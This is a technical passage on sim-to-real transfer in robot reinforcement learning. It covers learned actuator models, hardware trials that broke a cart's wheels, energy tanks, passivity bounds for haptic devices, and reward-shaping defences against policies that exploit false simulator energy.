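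Wrong masses distort the simulated energy, as they do in a Lagrangian network. If the simulated arm has half the true inertia, it can reproduce the recorded motion while its motor does half the work, so a good match in position is only weak evidence that the energy is correct.

Like other learned models, a learned actuator model can create energy. One quick test for an electric joint is to hold the command constant, move the simulated joint slowly out and back, and add up the work. The joint should return no more energy than it received. If it returns 1.2 joules for every joule put in, a policy could gain energy by repeating the motion.

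### A robot that throws and lifts

Fey and colleagues worked with a 60-kilogram four-legged robot with an arm on its back. The arm's gearboxes have friction and lag that are hard to model, and the motor current doesn't reliably indicate the output torque. Their *Unsupervised Actuator Net*, or UAN, takes the last 100 milliseconds of a joint's position and velocity errors and outputs a corrective torque, which the simulator adds to the commanded torque. Because the recordings don't include the correct torque correction, they trained the network by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for making the simulated joint follow the real one.

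The team collected the data in minutes by driving one joint at a time with square and sine waves, for about 50 seconds per joint, and then driving all the joints together with random torques for about five minutes.

To compare actuator models, they fixed the arm to a base, trained a throwing policy with each model, and ran the policies on the real arm:

| Simulator | Result on the real arm |
|---|---|
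| Default | Strayed widely and never threw the ball |
| Randomised gains, friction and motor inertia | Unstable |
| The same, with online adaptation | Unstable |
| Fitted friction, damping and motor inertia | Threw, but fell well short of its simulated throw |
| Network trained on torques estimated from current | Threw, but fell well short of its simulated throw |
| UAN | Longest throw, and closest to its simulated distance |

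Fey and colleagues present UAN as a defence against reward hacking. The default policy's failure fits that account, since the policy had trained with joints that responded better than the real ones. But the team didn't compare the mechanical work in the policy's simulated throw with what the arm could supply, so lag alone could also explain the failure.

After training in a simulator with UAN, the complete physical robot threw a 100-gram ball about 20 metres, slightly further than in simulation. It also lifted a 10-pound dumbbell above its body, although moving the arm's joints to an upright position couldn't raise even 5 pounds. The policy had learned to tip the body backwards and swing the weight up using the much stronger legs, which supplied the extra energy.

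The actuator model did not cover the strength of the arm itself. During development, two of its links broke and a third bent slightly, so the team had to reinforce the arm.

### Correcting a humanoid from walking data

Tests on a robot hanging in the air reveal little about how its motors behave under load, so Fey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Contact-UAN*, collected data from a walking humanoid, the 29-joint Unitree G1. Each simulated replay of that data has to begin with the right forces under the feet. In their simulator, raising the robot by 2 millimetres roughly halves the force from the ground. If the replay starts with that error, the network learns to compensate for the bad start instead of correcting the simulated motors. To prevent this, they trained a second set of networks to estimate, from the robot's own sensors, how far each standing foot should sink into the simulated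 floor.

The correction network trained on 6.5 minutes of walking data. It adjusts each joint's position target using the last 60 milliseconds of tracking error and joint speed. On data from running, which was not used in training, it reduced the error in the total commanded torque by 69%.

Policies trained with the correction also did better on the robot than those trained without it. They used 20% less torque at similar running speeds, and their error was 43% smaller when the robot pulled on an elastic band with a set force. When commanded to run at 3 metres per second, the robot ran at 3.13 with the corrected policy, but its motors overheated and it shut down within seconds with the uncorrected one.

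The jumping test is the most relevant to exploits. Two policies, one trained with the correction and one without, first learned to copy a recorded human jump, and both worked on the robot. The team then trained each one further with a reward for height. The corrected policy jumped higher and landed safely, even when pushed, but the uncorrected policy failed on landing. Fey and colleagues say this is consistent with a policy exploiting errors in the actuator model. The failure appeared only after training rewarded height, which supports their interpretation. However, they measured torque and motion, not energy, and poor shock absorption could also cause a bad landing.

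Keeping the conventional physics engine greatly reduced the amount of data needed. In a test between two simulators, a policy trained with five minutes of data for the correction network stayed up for the full 20 seconds. The best policy trained in a fully learned simulator lasted 38% of that time on average, despite about 33 hours of data. The team adapted the fully learned simulator from the Robotic World Model themselves and don't treat the comparison as definitive.

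Contact-UAN doesn't model motor temperature or interactions between joints. For running and jumping, the simulator applies the torque–speed limit before it adds the network's correction, so an engineer who copies this arrangement should also check the final torque against the limit.

### A muscle-driven arm

Schneider and colleagues applied the same idea to PAMY2, a four-joint arm that moves by inflating and deflating artificial muscles. The muscles pull on tendons, whose friction depends on the arm's position. The arm's response to a command also depends on what came before.

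The team recorded 2,500 random movements of two seconds each, about 1.4 hours in total. Their *Generalized Actuator Network* predicts the full joint torque. Because they could calculate how each torque affects the next position, they trained the network directly on position error, without reinforcement learning. On 800 new movements, it was 32% more accurate after one second than the same network trained on calculated torques. A physical formula with 37 fitted parameters and UAN, which was designed for motors with a position controller, were both substantially less accurate.

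Policies trained entirely in simulation then worked on the real arm in three tasks, each tested 100 times: reaching a pose, swinging a ball on a string into a cup, and returning table-tennis balls. The ball on the string weighed 54 grams, half as much as the end of the arm, and the arm had carried no such load in the recordings. Twenty minutes of recordings would probably have been too little, but just over half an hour was enough for the reaching task.

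In all three tasks, success fell when the team weakened the penalty on sudden changes in command. Weaker penalties produced jittery policies, but the recordings contained mostly smooth motion, so the network was extrapolating beyond its data. The penalty keeps the policy close to the motions the actuator model was fitted on. It also discourages fast flutter, the kind of motion that produced false thrust for the robotic fish.

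### Fitting and domain randomisation

The fitted actuator model fails if the policy does something the recordings don't cover, such as moving faster or carrying a heavier load, or if the machine changes as parts wear. PAMY2's tendons stretch, for example, so the team has to collect new data and retrain the network periodically.

Domain randomisation relies on the real machine resembling one of the sampled simulators, so it can't make up for an effect they all lack. Suppose an engineer varies a motor's strength by 20% either way in a model with no torque–speed curve. Near top speed, even the weakest sample provides 80% of full torque, while the real motor provides almost none. Widening the range to include the real value at high speed would add samples in which the motor is far too weak at low speed, and policies trained across such wide ranges tend to be cautious and inefficient.

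*KlaskTron* (Ramachandran, Schulz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays a tabletop game with magnetically driven strikers. Its actuator model is a network trained to predict a striker's next velocity from the previous 200 milliseconds of commands and motion. The paper gives the amount of training data as 12.5 minutes in one place and 23.2 minutes in another. Policies trained with this network and without randomisation worked on the real table, whereas those trained with an ideal PD controller and randomisation failed immediately because the motors couldn't follow their commands.

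This result is weaker evidence against randomisation than it seems. The published ranges cover only surface friction, bounciness and the mass of the ball. None of these affects the motors, so the experiment doesn't show what randomising delay and motor strength would do. The throwing test is better evidence because that team randomised the arm's gains, friction and motor inertia, and the policy was still unstable.

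Even after successful transfer, the robot won only one of ten games against a recreational human. It often missed the ball by 0.5 to 1.5 centimetres, partly because the magnetic link lags by about 0.4 centimetres when the striker changes direction.

The two methods work best together. An engineer can fit the actuator first and then randomise what remains uncertain or changes from day to day, as Fey and colleagues did in both of their projects. They fitted the throwing robot's arm and randomised its legs, and they trained the humanoid without randomised robot parameters but with varied ground friction, rough terrain and random pushes. Schneider and colleagues randomised the fit by training five networks and picking one at random for each time step, which reduced the loss of performance when they had little data.

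### The cart that broke its wheels

Xu and Tran's policy for balancing a pendulum on a cart worked on hardware because its simulator was detailed enough. The same approach failed on the harder task of swinging the pendulum up from hanging. Xu and Tran (2026), in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization*, trained a second policy for this task, with the balancing policy meant to take over after the swing-up.

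The simulator included friction, the 10-volt limit and the motor's loss of force at speed. The reward included penalties for moving the cart too fast or far from the centre, for letting the pendulum move away from upright, and for using voltage. The voltage penalty was only 1 point per step at the full 10 volts, compared with 10 points for a hanging pendulum. There was no penalty for sudden changes in voltage.

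The policy swung the pendulum up in simulation. In the laboratory, it switched the motor voltage from −6.5 to +9.1 volts in 20 milliseconds, and later from +8.3 to −6.9 volts in the same time. Based on the motor's published constants, the first switch changes the force on the cart by about 27 newtons, more than twice the weight of the cart and pendulum. The cart slipped as it reversed, its plastic wheels broke, and the researchers stopped the test after about two seconds.

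Adding moderate noise to the simulated measurements and commands produced the same violent switching, so a noisy simulation could have revealed the problem before any hardware broke.

Their first change was a low-pass filter, which smooths the voltage both in training and on the cart. At each step of length h, the filtered voltage y moves a fixed fraction of the way towards the policy's command u:

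$$y_{t+1} = y_t + \frac{h}{T}\,(u_t - y_t)$$

With h = 0.01 seconds and T = 0.3 seconds, the fraction is one thirtieth. A jump from −10 to +10 volts now changes the motor's voltage by only 0.67 volts in the first step, or 67 volts per second instead of more than 750. The policy can still pump energy into the pendulum, because the filter passes about 58% of a command that alternates at the pendulum's natural rate of about 0.75 swings per second. The filter passes only 5% of a command that alternates ten times per second, so the policy can no longer subject the motor to large, rapid voltage swings.

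They also randomised three motor parameters: the rotor's inertia, the torque per ampere, and the voltage the motor generates as it turns. The range grew from zero to ±5% over the first 100 training episodes. The policy trained this way swung the real pendulum up and could do so again after a knock brought it down.

The filter alone wasn't enough, since policies trained without randomisation never got the real pendulum near upright. Broader randomisation also failed. A policy trained with every physical parameter varying by up to 10% succeeded in all 100 simulated runs with moderate noise, but it swung the real pendulum for 200 seconds without getting it high enough for the balancing policy to take over. Xu and Tran describe these results as evidence from a limited set of tests. They trained only one policy with the successful settings, so its success may have been partly luck.

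The broken wheels show what can happen when training ignores an actuator limit, but nobody measured an energy gain. Raising this pendulum from hanging to upright takes only about 1.5 joules, which the real motor could easily have supplied, since by the published constants it can deliver nearly 10 watts. The hardware couldn't withstand the speed of the reversals. However, the successful policy brought the pendulum near upright in about 2 seconds in simulation, while the real system took 15 to 40 seconds to balance it. These times measure slightly different things, but the gap is large enough to justify comparing the motor's work in simulation and on hardware.

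### Simulated scores and real swing-ups

A 2024 competition tested four learned controllers on the same kind of task, using a real double pendulum. One motor drove either the elbow (the *acrobot* version) or the shoulder (the *pendubot* version), and the other joint received only slight help against friction. The controller had to swing both links upright and hold them there while the organisers applied random disturbances. The simulation score, which had a maximum of 1, rewarded speed, smoothness and low energy use.

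| Controller | Acrobot, simulated score | Acrobot, real successes | Pendubot, simulated score | Pendubot, real successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HistorySAC | 0.66 | 1 of 10 | 0.68 | 7 of 10 |
| AR-EAPO | 0.63 | 8 of 10 | 0.66 | 10 of 10 |
| EvolSAC | 0.52 | 0 of 10 | 0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| MC-PILCO | 0.31 | 10 of 10 | 0.48 | 10 of 10 |

MC-PILCO had the lowest simulated scores but was the most reliable controller on hardware. It had an advantage because it learns a model of the pendulum from recordings, and its team retrained it on recordings of the real pendulum for the hardware rounds. Its simulated scores and hardware successes therefore come from different policies.

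AR-EAPO is harder to explain. It trained only in simulation, with no randomisation and no learned model, and still succeeded in 18 of 20 trials. Wiebe and colleagues attribute this to a training objective that rewards variety, which made the policy practise from many different states. HistorySAC had both randomisation and the parameter fit described above, yet did much worse on the acrobot. Fitting and randomisation clearly don't guarantee transfer, and a policy can sometimes transfer without much of either. (The organisers had given every team a model with fitted parameters, so no one started from a crude simulator.)

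The EvolSAC team fine-tuned its policy directly on the competition's simulated score, which could have fitted the policy to quirks of the simulator. But the team also missed the final event, where the other teams adjusted their controllers on site. It found that the torque limit in training was crucial, because high limits made the system unstable and lower ones gave more robust policies.

### A staged hardware trial

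A hardware trial should expose a bad actuator model before the machine is damaged. The first stage takes little effort and consists of running the policy in simulation with sensor noise, extra delay and a weaker motor, and looking for rapid reversals or long periods at a limit.

The next step is to calibrate the motors without running the policy. Lifting a 2-kilogram weight by half a metre takes 9.8 joules of mechanical work. If the motor draws 1.5 amperes at 24 volts for the half second the lift takes, it uses 18 joules of electrical energy, so its efficiency is about 54%. Repeating this at several loads and speeds gives a rough conversion between simulated work and electrical energy, even on a robot without torque sensors.

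The policy can then run briefly with low limits on torque and power, perhaps a quarter of the motors' ratings, with a tether or soft stops to catch the machine. The simulation needs the same limits for a meaningful comparison. If the robot can't hold itself up at those limits, the trial should start with an easier task. Fey and colleagues, for instance, had their robot lift a 5-pound dumbbell before trying 10 pounds.

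At each stage, the engineer compares the simulated work with the measured mechanical work and electrical energy for the same task. If the simulated motors do 20 joules of work, a motor with 54% efficiency should draw about 37. The pattern of any mismatch points to a cause:

| Observation | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The real motion falls short while a motor is at its limit | The simulated actuator is too strong |
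| The motion matches, but the motors draw 60 joules instead of 37 | The model omits a loss, or its masses are too low |
| The motion has the right shape but arrives late | The model has too little delay |
| The motors reverse far more often than in simulation | The policy is reacting to noise or delay |

If the motion and energy both agree to within, say, 20%, the engineer can raise the limits and run the policy for longer. Longer runs matter because heat builds up slowly. The uncorrected humanoid policy worked at 2.5 metres per second over a 9-metre course, but at 3 metres per second it overheated the motors after a few seconds.

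The team should write down the grounds for stopping before the trial and automate as many as possible. Reasonable ones include:

- a torque, speed or power above the limit for that stage
- a command that changes faster than the drive can safely follow
- electrical energy more than 50% above the prediction over any one-second window
- a difference between motor position and load position, which indicates slipping or a failing part
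- a motor temperature approaching its rated maximum
- new noise, looseness or visible bending.

The percentages are judgements and should be tighter on an expensive machine, but even a crude rule can help. The cart's voltage first jumped by 8 volts in a single 10-millisecond step, or 800 volts per second. An automatic stop set at 300 volts per second would have cut the power then, more than a second before the researchers ended the test.

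After a test is stopped, the recording of the failed run is useful for refitting the actuator model. The retrained policy should then start again at the lowest limits, because it may fail in a different way.

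## Limiting the energy a controller can inject

A hardware trial reveals false energy only in the situations it covers. An engineer can also build a limit into the controller so that it applies in untested situations too. The strictest limits cap the energy the motors can put into the machine. Softer ones lower the policy's reward when it uses energy or appears to break the equations of motion. None of them stops every kind of false energy.

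### Why a passive controller runs out

In a passive system, the stored energy S(t) can rise by no more than the energy that flows in. If P_in is the power flowing in, then

$$S(t) - S(0) \;\le\; \int_0^t P_{\text{in}}\,ds$$

The two sides differ by the energy lost to friction. Stored energy can't fall below zero, so no one can take out more than they put in plus the initial stored energy, S(0). A wound spring holding 3 joules can do at most 3 joules of work on a plant, regardless of how it unwinds.

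Zanella, Palli and colleagues (2023), in *Learning passive policies with virtual energy tanks in robotics*, write the same condition for a robot arm that isn't touching anything:

$$\dot E = \dot q^{\top}\tau - \dot q^{\top} D\,\dot q \;\le\; \dot q^{\top}\tau$$

E is the arm's mechanical energy, τ the joint torques, q̇ the joint speeds and D the friction. The arm never gains more energy than its motors supply, but the motors draw on a battery or the mains, which for most purposes never runs out. To make the controller passive, an engineer gives it a finite store of energy and subtracts all the work it does on the arm from that store. Once the store is empty, the controller can return only the energy it takes back from the arm, so it can't keep adding more.

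A PD controller with a fixed target is passive, as were the wave-energy policies that could set only a non-negative damping. A PD controller is no longer passive when a policy keeps moving its target, because each jump can add energy to the virtual spring.

Roboticists value passivity mainly because two passive systems remain passive when connected. A passive robot pressing on a table can't create a vibration that keeps growing, even if nobody has modelled the table. Conversely, if a controller isn't passive, there is some passive object that would make the robot unstable, a result Zanella and colleagues take from earlier work.

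### An energy tank, step by step

An *energy tank* is a running account, kept in software, of how much work the controller may still do. It starts with a budget e₀. After each sampling interval, the controller deducts the work that the motors did:

$$e_{k+1} = e_k - \max\big(0,\; w_k^{\top}(q_{k+1} - q_k)\big)$$

Here w_k is the torque during interval k, and q_k and q_{k+1} are the joint positions at its start and end. Before each new command, the controller checks the tank and applies the command only if the level is above a small reserve. Otherwise, it sets the motor torque to zero.

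Suppose a joint with an inertia of 1 kilogram metre squared starts from rest with 5 joules in the tank and no reserve. The policy commands 50 newton-metres in either direction, and each interval lasts 20 milliseconds.

| Interval | Torque (Nm) | Movement (rad) | Motor work (J) | Tank afterwards (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | −50 | 0.03 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
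| 4 | 50 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 50 | 0.05 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 6 | 0 (cut) | 0.06 | 0 | −1.0 |

In interval 3 the motor brakes the joint and absorbs 1.5 joules, but the tank's level doesn't rise. Zanella and colleagues chose this rule because many machines can't recover braking energy. In interval 5 the motor uses 1 joule more than the tank holds, because the check happens before the motor does its work. A reserve at least as large as the most work the motors can do in one interval would prevent this. From interval 6 the joint coasts at 3 radians per second with 4.5 joules of kinetic energy.

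The energy account is exact for an interval of any length if the torque stays constant during it and the position sensor is at the motor. If a fast PD loop changes the torque between the policy's commands, the tank has to update at the same rate as that loop.

Cutting the torque isn't always safe. An arm holding a 2-kilogram weight half a metre above a table will drop it if it loses torque, releasing 9.8 joules. The drop doesn't violate passivity, since the energy was already stored, but it may still hurt someone. Applying brakes is often better than cutting the torque.

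A tank that starts with a million joules is formally passive, but its budget is too large to protect anyone. Zanella and colleagues therefore estimate the *task energy*, the smallest budget with which the tank never empties. They run the policy without a limit for 100 normal episodes, take the highest energy use, and recommend starting the tank slightly above it. If the tank later empties, the run is abnormal.

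This estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation. If the simulated motors are stronger than the real ones, the budget will be too large. Comparing it with the energy the hardware could supply in the same time can reveal this error.

### Adding the tank after training or during it

Zanella and colleagues tested both options in MuJoCo. They first added a tank, without retraining, to a policy that someone else had trained to open a door with a seven-joint arm. They then applied an outside force strong enough to drain the tank. The policy's energy use kept growing without the tank but stopped at the budget with it. They don't report how often the arm still opened the door.

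The second test used a tank throughout training. A motor had to swing a rod from hanging to upright and hold it there. The tank's energy budget was the task energy of a policy trained without a tank, and an episode ended when the tank ran out of energy. Over five training runs with the tank and five without, both policies reached about the same return and final position error. The policy trained with the tank used less energy and moved more smoothly. During training, the policy without a tank at times used almost 50 times as much energy. The tank slowed learning because it cut short some of the policy's exploration.

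These tests used different tasks, so they don't show which option is better. The tests also don't show that a tank prevents exploits, because neither simulation contained a known source of false energy. Using a tank during training has one clear advantage when training on a real robot, where early random commands can be dangerous.

Training with a tank also creates an opportunity for reward hacking. If a policy loses 1 point per step and an episode lasts 500 steps, a policy that fails the task scores −500. If an empty tank ends the episode, the policy could instead score −20 by wasting energy until the tank empties at step 20. Zanella and colleagues therefore require a reward that is never negative when an empty tank ends the episode. The alternative is to let the episode continue and include the tank level in the policy's observations, which may require retuning the training.

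### How sampling adds energy

A controller on a real machine can inject energy even when its formula describes a perfect spring. The standard example is a *haptic device*, a motorised handle that lets a person feel virtual objects. To imitate a wall, the computer measures how far the handle has gone past the wall's surface and pushes back with a force proportional to that distance. It measures at intervals of T and holds the force constant between measurements.

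Suppose the person pushes the handle into a wall of stiffness K at a steady speed v to a depth d, then lets it out at the same speed. On the way in, the force is out of date and therefore too low, by KvT/2 on average. On the way out, it is too high by the same amount, so the wall returns KvTd more energy than it received. A damper of strength b in the handle would remove 2bvd over the same movement, which cancels the gain when b = KT/2.

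Colgate and Schenkel derived the full condition in the 1990s:

$$b > \frac{KT}{2} + |B|$$

where b is the physical damping of the device and B is the virtual damping that the computer adds to the wall. With K = 10,000 newtons per metre, T = 1 millisecond and B = 0, the physical damping must exceed 5 newton-seconds per metre. Virtual damping can't substitute for it. It actually raises the requirement, because the computer estimates speed from past positions, so the damping force also arrives late.

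Roberts, Moore and Colgate (2024), in *A New Expression for the Passivity Bound*, give the original condition in its general form:

$$b > \frac{T}{2}\;\frac{\mathrm{Re}\big[(1 - e^{-j\omega T})\,H(e^{j\omega T})\big]}{1 - \cos\omega T} \qquad \text{for } 0 \le \omega \le \pi/T$$

H describes how the computer turns measured positions into force, ω is the frequency of the motion, and j is the square root of −1. For a spring and a damper that uses the last two positions, H = K + B(1 − e^{−jωT})/T. The right-hand side simplifies to KT/2 − B cos ωT, whose largest value is KT/2 + |B|, so the two forms agree. Roberts and colleagues found that one step in the original derivation was not properly justified, but they supplied a proof and the condition still holds.

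Under the same formula, if the force of a pure spring arrives one full sample late, the required damping rises to 3KT/2, or 15 newton-seconds per metre in the example above.

The condition assumes a linear controller and ignores noise and the response times of sensors and amplifiers. It is also stricter than stability requires. Hulin, Preusche and Hirzinger show in *Stability Boundary for Haptic Rendering* that, for a device touching a virtual wall, the passive settings are only part of a larger stable region. Passivity guarantees stability with any passive user, but the device may also be stable in a particular person's hand at settings that violate the condition.

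The formula gives a sense of scale for neural-network policies, though it doesn't apply to them directly because they aren't linear springs. A policy that runs 50 times a second and reacts to joint position like a spring with a stiffness of 400 newton-metres per radian would need about 4 newton-metre-seconds per radian of physical damping. A PD loop with the same stiffness running 1,000 times a second would need only 0.2. This is a good reason to leave stiff reactions to a fast low-level controller.

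An energy tank can also limit the leak, because the energy it tracks, torque times actual movement, includes the excess. *A novel theory for sampled data system passivity* describes another solution, which connects a physical device to a digital simulation so that the pair stays passive at any sampling rate.

### Policies built from a potential field

Another approach is to restrict the policy to forces that behave like gravity. Feirstein, Koryakovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement learning of potential fields to achieve limit-cycle walking*, let a policy learn a potential energy ψ for every pose q, then calculate the torques as

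$$\tau(q) = -\nabla_q\,\psi(q)$$

The torques always push toward lower ψ. The work they do between two poses depends only on the difference in ψ, so a movement that returns to its starting pose gains no energy. An unrestricted policy can choose the torque at each joint separately and may gain energy each time it repeats such a movement.

They tested this on a simple simulated walker with two massless legs, a 1-kilogram mass at the hip and tiny masses at the feet. It can walk down a gentle slope without motors, gaining 0.0166 joules from gravity per step and losing the same amount when a foot lands. On flat ground, the motors have to supply that energy instead. They fitted both kinds of policy to the torques needed for the downhill gait, then improved them by reinforcement learning. In a harder version, with feet ten times heavier, neither policy could make the walker walk before reinforcement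 learning.

| Feet | Policy | Peak energy above standing upright | Largest disturbance survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Unrestricted | 0.026 J | 0.03 rad/s |
| Light | Potential field | 0.019 J | None |
| Heavy | Unrestricted | 0.215 J | 0.05 rad/s |
| Heavy | Potential field | 0.062 J | 0.02 rad/s |

The disturbance was a sudden change in the speed of the standing leg. The potential-field policies stayed at lower energies but were easier to knock over and took longer to learn. Feirstein and colleagues caution that results varied too much between training runs to compare energy accurately. The listed motor work, 1.3 to 1.5 joules, is also far more than ankle torques of about 0.04 newton-metres could do in one step.

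A policy that cannot gain energy on a closed loop can still keep a walker going because the legs swap roles at each footfall. The standing leg becomes the swinging leg, so the pose jumps from the bottom of the potential back to the top without the motors doing any work. A torque of 0.04 newton-metres over a swing of about 0.4 radians supplies 0.016 joules, close to the energy lost at each landing. The field therefore limits the energy added in a single step, but not the total added over a long walk. The peak energies in the table are measurements, not limits chosen in advance, and Feirstein and colleagues leave setting a desired limit to future work.

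### Charging for energy in the reward

Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping, or H-EARS, puts the limit in the reward. Liao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Energy-Aware Reward Shaping*, replace the usual reward r with

$$r' = r + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) - \lambda\,a^{\top} Q\,a$$

Here s and s′ are the states before and after the step, γ is a discount slightly below 1, and Φ combines a measure of task progress with the negative of the machine's mechanical energy. The last term penalises large commands a, with weights Q and λ.

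The part with Φ rewards the policy for shedding energy and charges it for gaining energy, whatever the source. That sounds like a defence against false energy, but the charges and refunds cancel over a run:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Over a long run, the first term on the right approaches zero, and the policy can't change the second. Such shaping can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best. If the best policy in the simulator uses an exploit, that policy is still the best with shaping.

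Only the penalty on commands changes that, and it applies to motor effort alone. Because it doesn't penalize energy gained from solver errors, it makes exploiting those errors more attractive relative to using the motors.

H-EARS often improved scores on four standard simulated tasks. With the learning algorithm SAC, the four-legged Ant's average return rose from 3,157 to 4,183. With another algorithm, DDPG, it fell from 610 to 456 and varied much more between runs. Liao and colleagues attribute this to reduced exploration and to the policy settling into passive, low-energy postures such as crouching. With only five runs per setting and so much variation, the fall could be chance, though they report that removing the command penalty restored the original performance. The tests measured returns and learning speed but did not measure unexplained energy.

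### Penalising impossible motion

PIPER, from Chandra, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization*, penalises the policy when its torques don't match the resulting motion. A neural network predicts the joint accelerations that a command will cause. The method then calculates the torque that the equations of motion would need for those accelerations and subtracts the torque a that the policy commanded:

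$$\text{residual} = M(q)\,\hat{\ddot q} + b(q,\dot q) - a$$

M is the mass matrix, the hat marks the predicted acceleration, and b contains gravity, rotational effects and contact forces. Training penalises the square of the residual. If an integration error accelerates the arm more than its motors could, the residual should be large.

Chandra and colleagues say that this stops policies from exploiting integration errors, and that ordinary policies jitter because they exploit these errors. They trained a simulated seven-joint arm on four tasks, with five training runs per method. In the task of sliding an object to a target, PIPER raised the success rate from 85% to 92% and cut the final error from 50 to 20 millimetres. It also reduced variation between tests and needed less training.

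None of these experiments tests the claim about integration errors, because the researchers didn't measure energy errors, change the simulator's 2-millisecond time step or run the policies on hardware. Smoother commands alone could explain the better precision. A direct test would be to run policies trained with and without the penalty at several step sizes and compare their R and scores.

The method can also miss false energy, because it takes M and the contact forces from the simulator, including any errors in them. When a contact solver flings an object away, the false energy enters through a recorded contact force, so the equations still balance and the residual may stay small.

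A more general defence is Modification-Considering Value Learning, which screens the experiences a policy learns from. When a reward differs from what a learned reward model predicts, the method trains two temporary copies of the policy, one with the new experience and one without. It rejects the experience if the first copy scores lower by the learner's current standards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested it on an Ant with a simulated sensor fault that added a bonus of ten times the contact force whenever the Ant hit the ground hard while running fast. An ordinary learner pursued the bonus and walked worse, whereas the screened one performed about as well as a policy trained on the true reward. Training took three times as long. A simpler method that froze the reward model after early random motion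 did equally well on average in this test, so the screening may not have been necessary. More importantly, the fault was in the reward, not the physics. The method compared the two copies by running them in the simulator, so a policy that used false energy to run faster would score higher and pass the screening.

### What the limits cost

A tight energy budget can leave a robot without enough energy to recover from a disturbance. A robot that normally uses 20 joules may need 30 to recover from a shove, and a tank holding 21 would cut its motors partway through. The pendulum test suggests that a limit needn't reduce performance under normal conditions, but it didn't include shoves. An engineer can estimate the budget from disturbed runs as well as normal ones, but the limit will then be looser.

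Walking, swimming and flying need a constant supply of energy, so any fixed budget eventually runs out. Zanella and colleagues acknowledge that such tasks go beyond passive designs. One option is to refill the tank at a set rate. A tank that holds at most 100 joules and refills at 200 watts can release no more than 100 + 200t joules in t seconds. The controller is no longer passive, but its average power is still limited. An engineer can base that limit on the battery or the motors' continuous rating.

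Measurement errors are harder to handle on hardware, where many robots can only estimate torque from motor current. If the estimate is 20% too low, a 10-joule tank allows 12.5 joules of work. Counting the electrical energy the motors draw, without credit for energy they return, is usually safer. This overstates the mechanical work, so the budget has to be larger.

Penalties are more flexible than tanks, since a policy can still use a lot of energy when the task justifies it. But a policy can also accept the penalty to collect a larger false reward, for example when a false jump earns 100 points and the penalty is 5. Penalties can also steer a policy towards the edge of what is allowed. Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator*, trained policies to reduce heat or shutdowns in a simulated particle accelerator while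 keeping the energy given to the beam within a narrow band. With a penalty for leaving the band, the policy for the smallest problem settled at its lower edge, which isn't cheating but leaves no room for error in the model. On the largest problem, with 197 accelerating cavities, policies trained this way often missed the band altogether.

### Matching the limit to the source

An ordinary tank counts only the work done by the motors. In the example of the cart that clipped a post, the solver added 7.29 joules in one step while the motor did 0.42 joules of work. The tank would have deducted only the 0.42 joules. In simulation, an engineer could also deduct any positive R above its normal range, so that false energy from the solver drained the tank too. None of the studies above tried this.

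| Source of false energy | Most useful limit | Why an ordinary tank isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
| Solver error | Repair the solver, and end episodes with an abnormal R | It doesn't count energy from the solver |
| Ideal actuator | Limits on torque, speed and power, plus a tank | It allows short bursts of any power |
| Missing loss | A tank on the hardware, with a budget from simulation | In simulation, its account looks normal |
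| Missing reaction force | Correct the model, and check momentum | It treats the force as ordinary motor work |
| Sampling or delay | Faster control, lower stiffness or more physical damping | It stops the motors only after the energy has built up |

An energy tank can also reveal that a simulation leaves out a loss. If a task takes 12 joules in a frictionless simulation and 16 on the real machine, a tank holding 13 will run out of energy before the task is finished. This shows that the real task needs more energy than the simulation predicted, though it doesn't identify the missing loss.

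Sometimes the limit belongs on the equipment that represents the environment. On the wave-energy test rig, the policy drew power from the motor that stood in for the sea. Still water should supply no net energy, so a 1-joule tank on that motor would have caught the exploit. The tank would have emptied in about 0.3 seconds at the reported 3.69 watts, or in about 7 seconds at 0.15 watts, the most that the published force and ripple allow.

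For most robots, realistic limits on torque, speed and power should come first, because they take little computation and apply in every episode. An energy tank is worth adding when the robot works near people, touches unmodelled objects, or learns on real hardware. Energy and physics penalties can make a policy more efficient and easier to train, but engineers shouldn't rely on them to prevent false energy.
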